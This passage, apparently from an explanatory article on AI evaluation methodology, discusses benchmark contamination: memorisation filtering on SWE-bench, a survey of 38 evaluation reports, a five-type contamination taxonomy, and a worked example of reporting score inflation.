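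*Section 6*, from the same notes, reports that Mythos Preview's gains on SWE-bench persisted at every probability threshold Anthropic used to filter out suspected memorisation. Anthropic left out another benchmark, MMMU-Pro, because it couldn't resolve its concerns about contamination.

This is good evidence that recited fixes don't explain the model's improvement, but weaker evidence against looser kinds of memory. The auditor might assign a low probability when a model remembers which function to change but writes its own code. Filtering also doesn't measure how much memorisation inflated the score, since the model might have solved some of the flagged tasks without it.

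### What a report should state

Few published evaluations give enough detail for readers to judge the effect of exposure. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, had two coders examine one evaluation in each of 38 documents, which were system cards, benchmark papers and outside evaluations. Only 21% mentioned any controls for leaked test items, and 5% described them fully. These rates are rough because the coders often disagreed. Their agreement on individual questions ranged from 0 to 0.35, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, partly because so many documents reported nothing.

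Angulo and colleagues divide contamination into five types, according to where the information about the answer came from:

| Type | Source of the information |
|---|---|
| Direct | The test item itself, in any wording |
| Derivative | The documents from which someone wrote the item |
| Temporal | Text about later events that reveal the answer |
| Distributional | Many other items with the same pattern |
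| Acquired | Something the model found during the test, such as a web page or an old copy of the repaired code |

Keeping a test private prevents only direct contamination. Acquired contamination isn't memorisation, because the answer didn't come from training. Searching the corpus or retraining the model won't reveal it, so the tester has to check the run's logs. None of the 38 documents covered all five types.

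Angulo and colleagues propose a form that records whether the tester controlled each type. "Unknown" is a valid entry, preferably with a reason: nobody outside the company could check, nobody did check, or the company is withholding the answer. The form doesn't ask for an estimate of inflation, so a report on memorisation needs more. For the worked example, before any retraining, it might say:

| What to state | Entry |
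|---|---|
| Definition | An answer counts as memorised if it depended on training on the problem or on text that gave its answer |
| Search method | String and embedding searches of the whole corpus, with candidates checked by hand; 60 of 500 problems found |
| Matched items | 60 clean problems, paired by topic, length and difficulty before scoring |
| Inflation | 1.8 points of a 67.4% score; 95% interval 0 to 3.6 |
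| Control benchmark | On a second maths test with no known leaks, the model leads a similar model by 1 point, compared with 4 points here |
| Untested exposure | Source documents not searched; gains on clean problems not measured; no web access or tools during the test |

The control benchmark matters because practice on leaked problems can raise accuracy on clean problems as much as on the leaked ones, as it did for the murder mysteries in MuSR. A larger lead on this benchmark than on the control could be a sign of this effect, though a 3-point difference could also be chance.

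Missed copies can distort the estimate more than sampling error. If a tenth of the supposedly clean problems had also leaked, and exposure helped just as much on them, there would be 104 exposed problems instead of 60. The matched group would also contain some of these leaked problems, so the true gap would be about 16.7 points and the inflation 3.5 points, almost twice the estimate. To limit this risk, the tester can pick 50 clean problems at random and search much more thoroughly for reworded copies of them. If none turn up, the share of clean problems with copies that such a search could find is probably below 6%.
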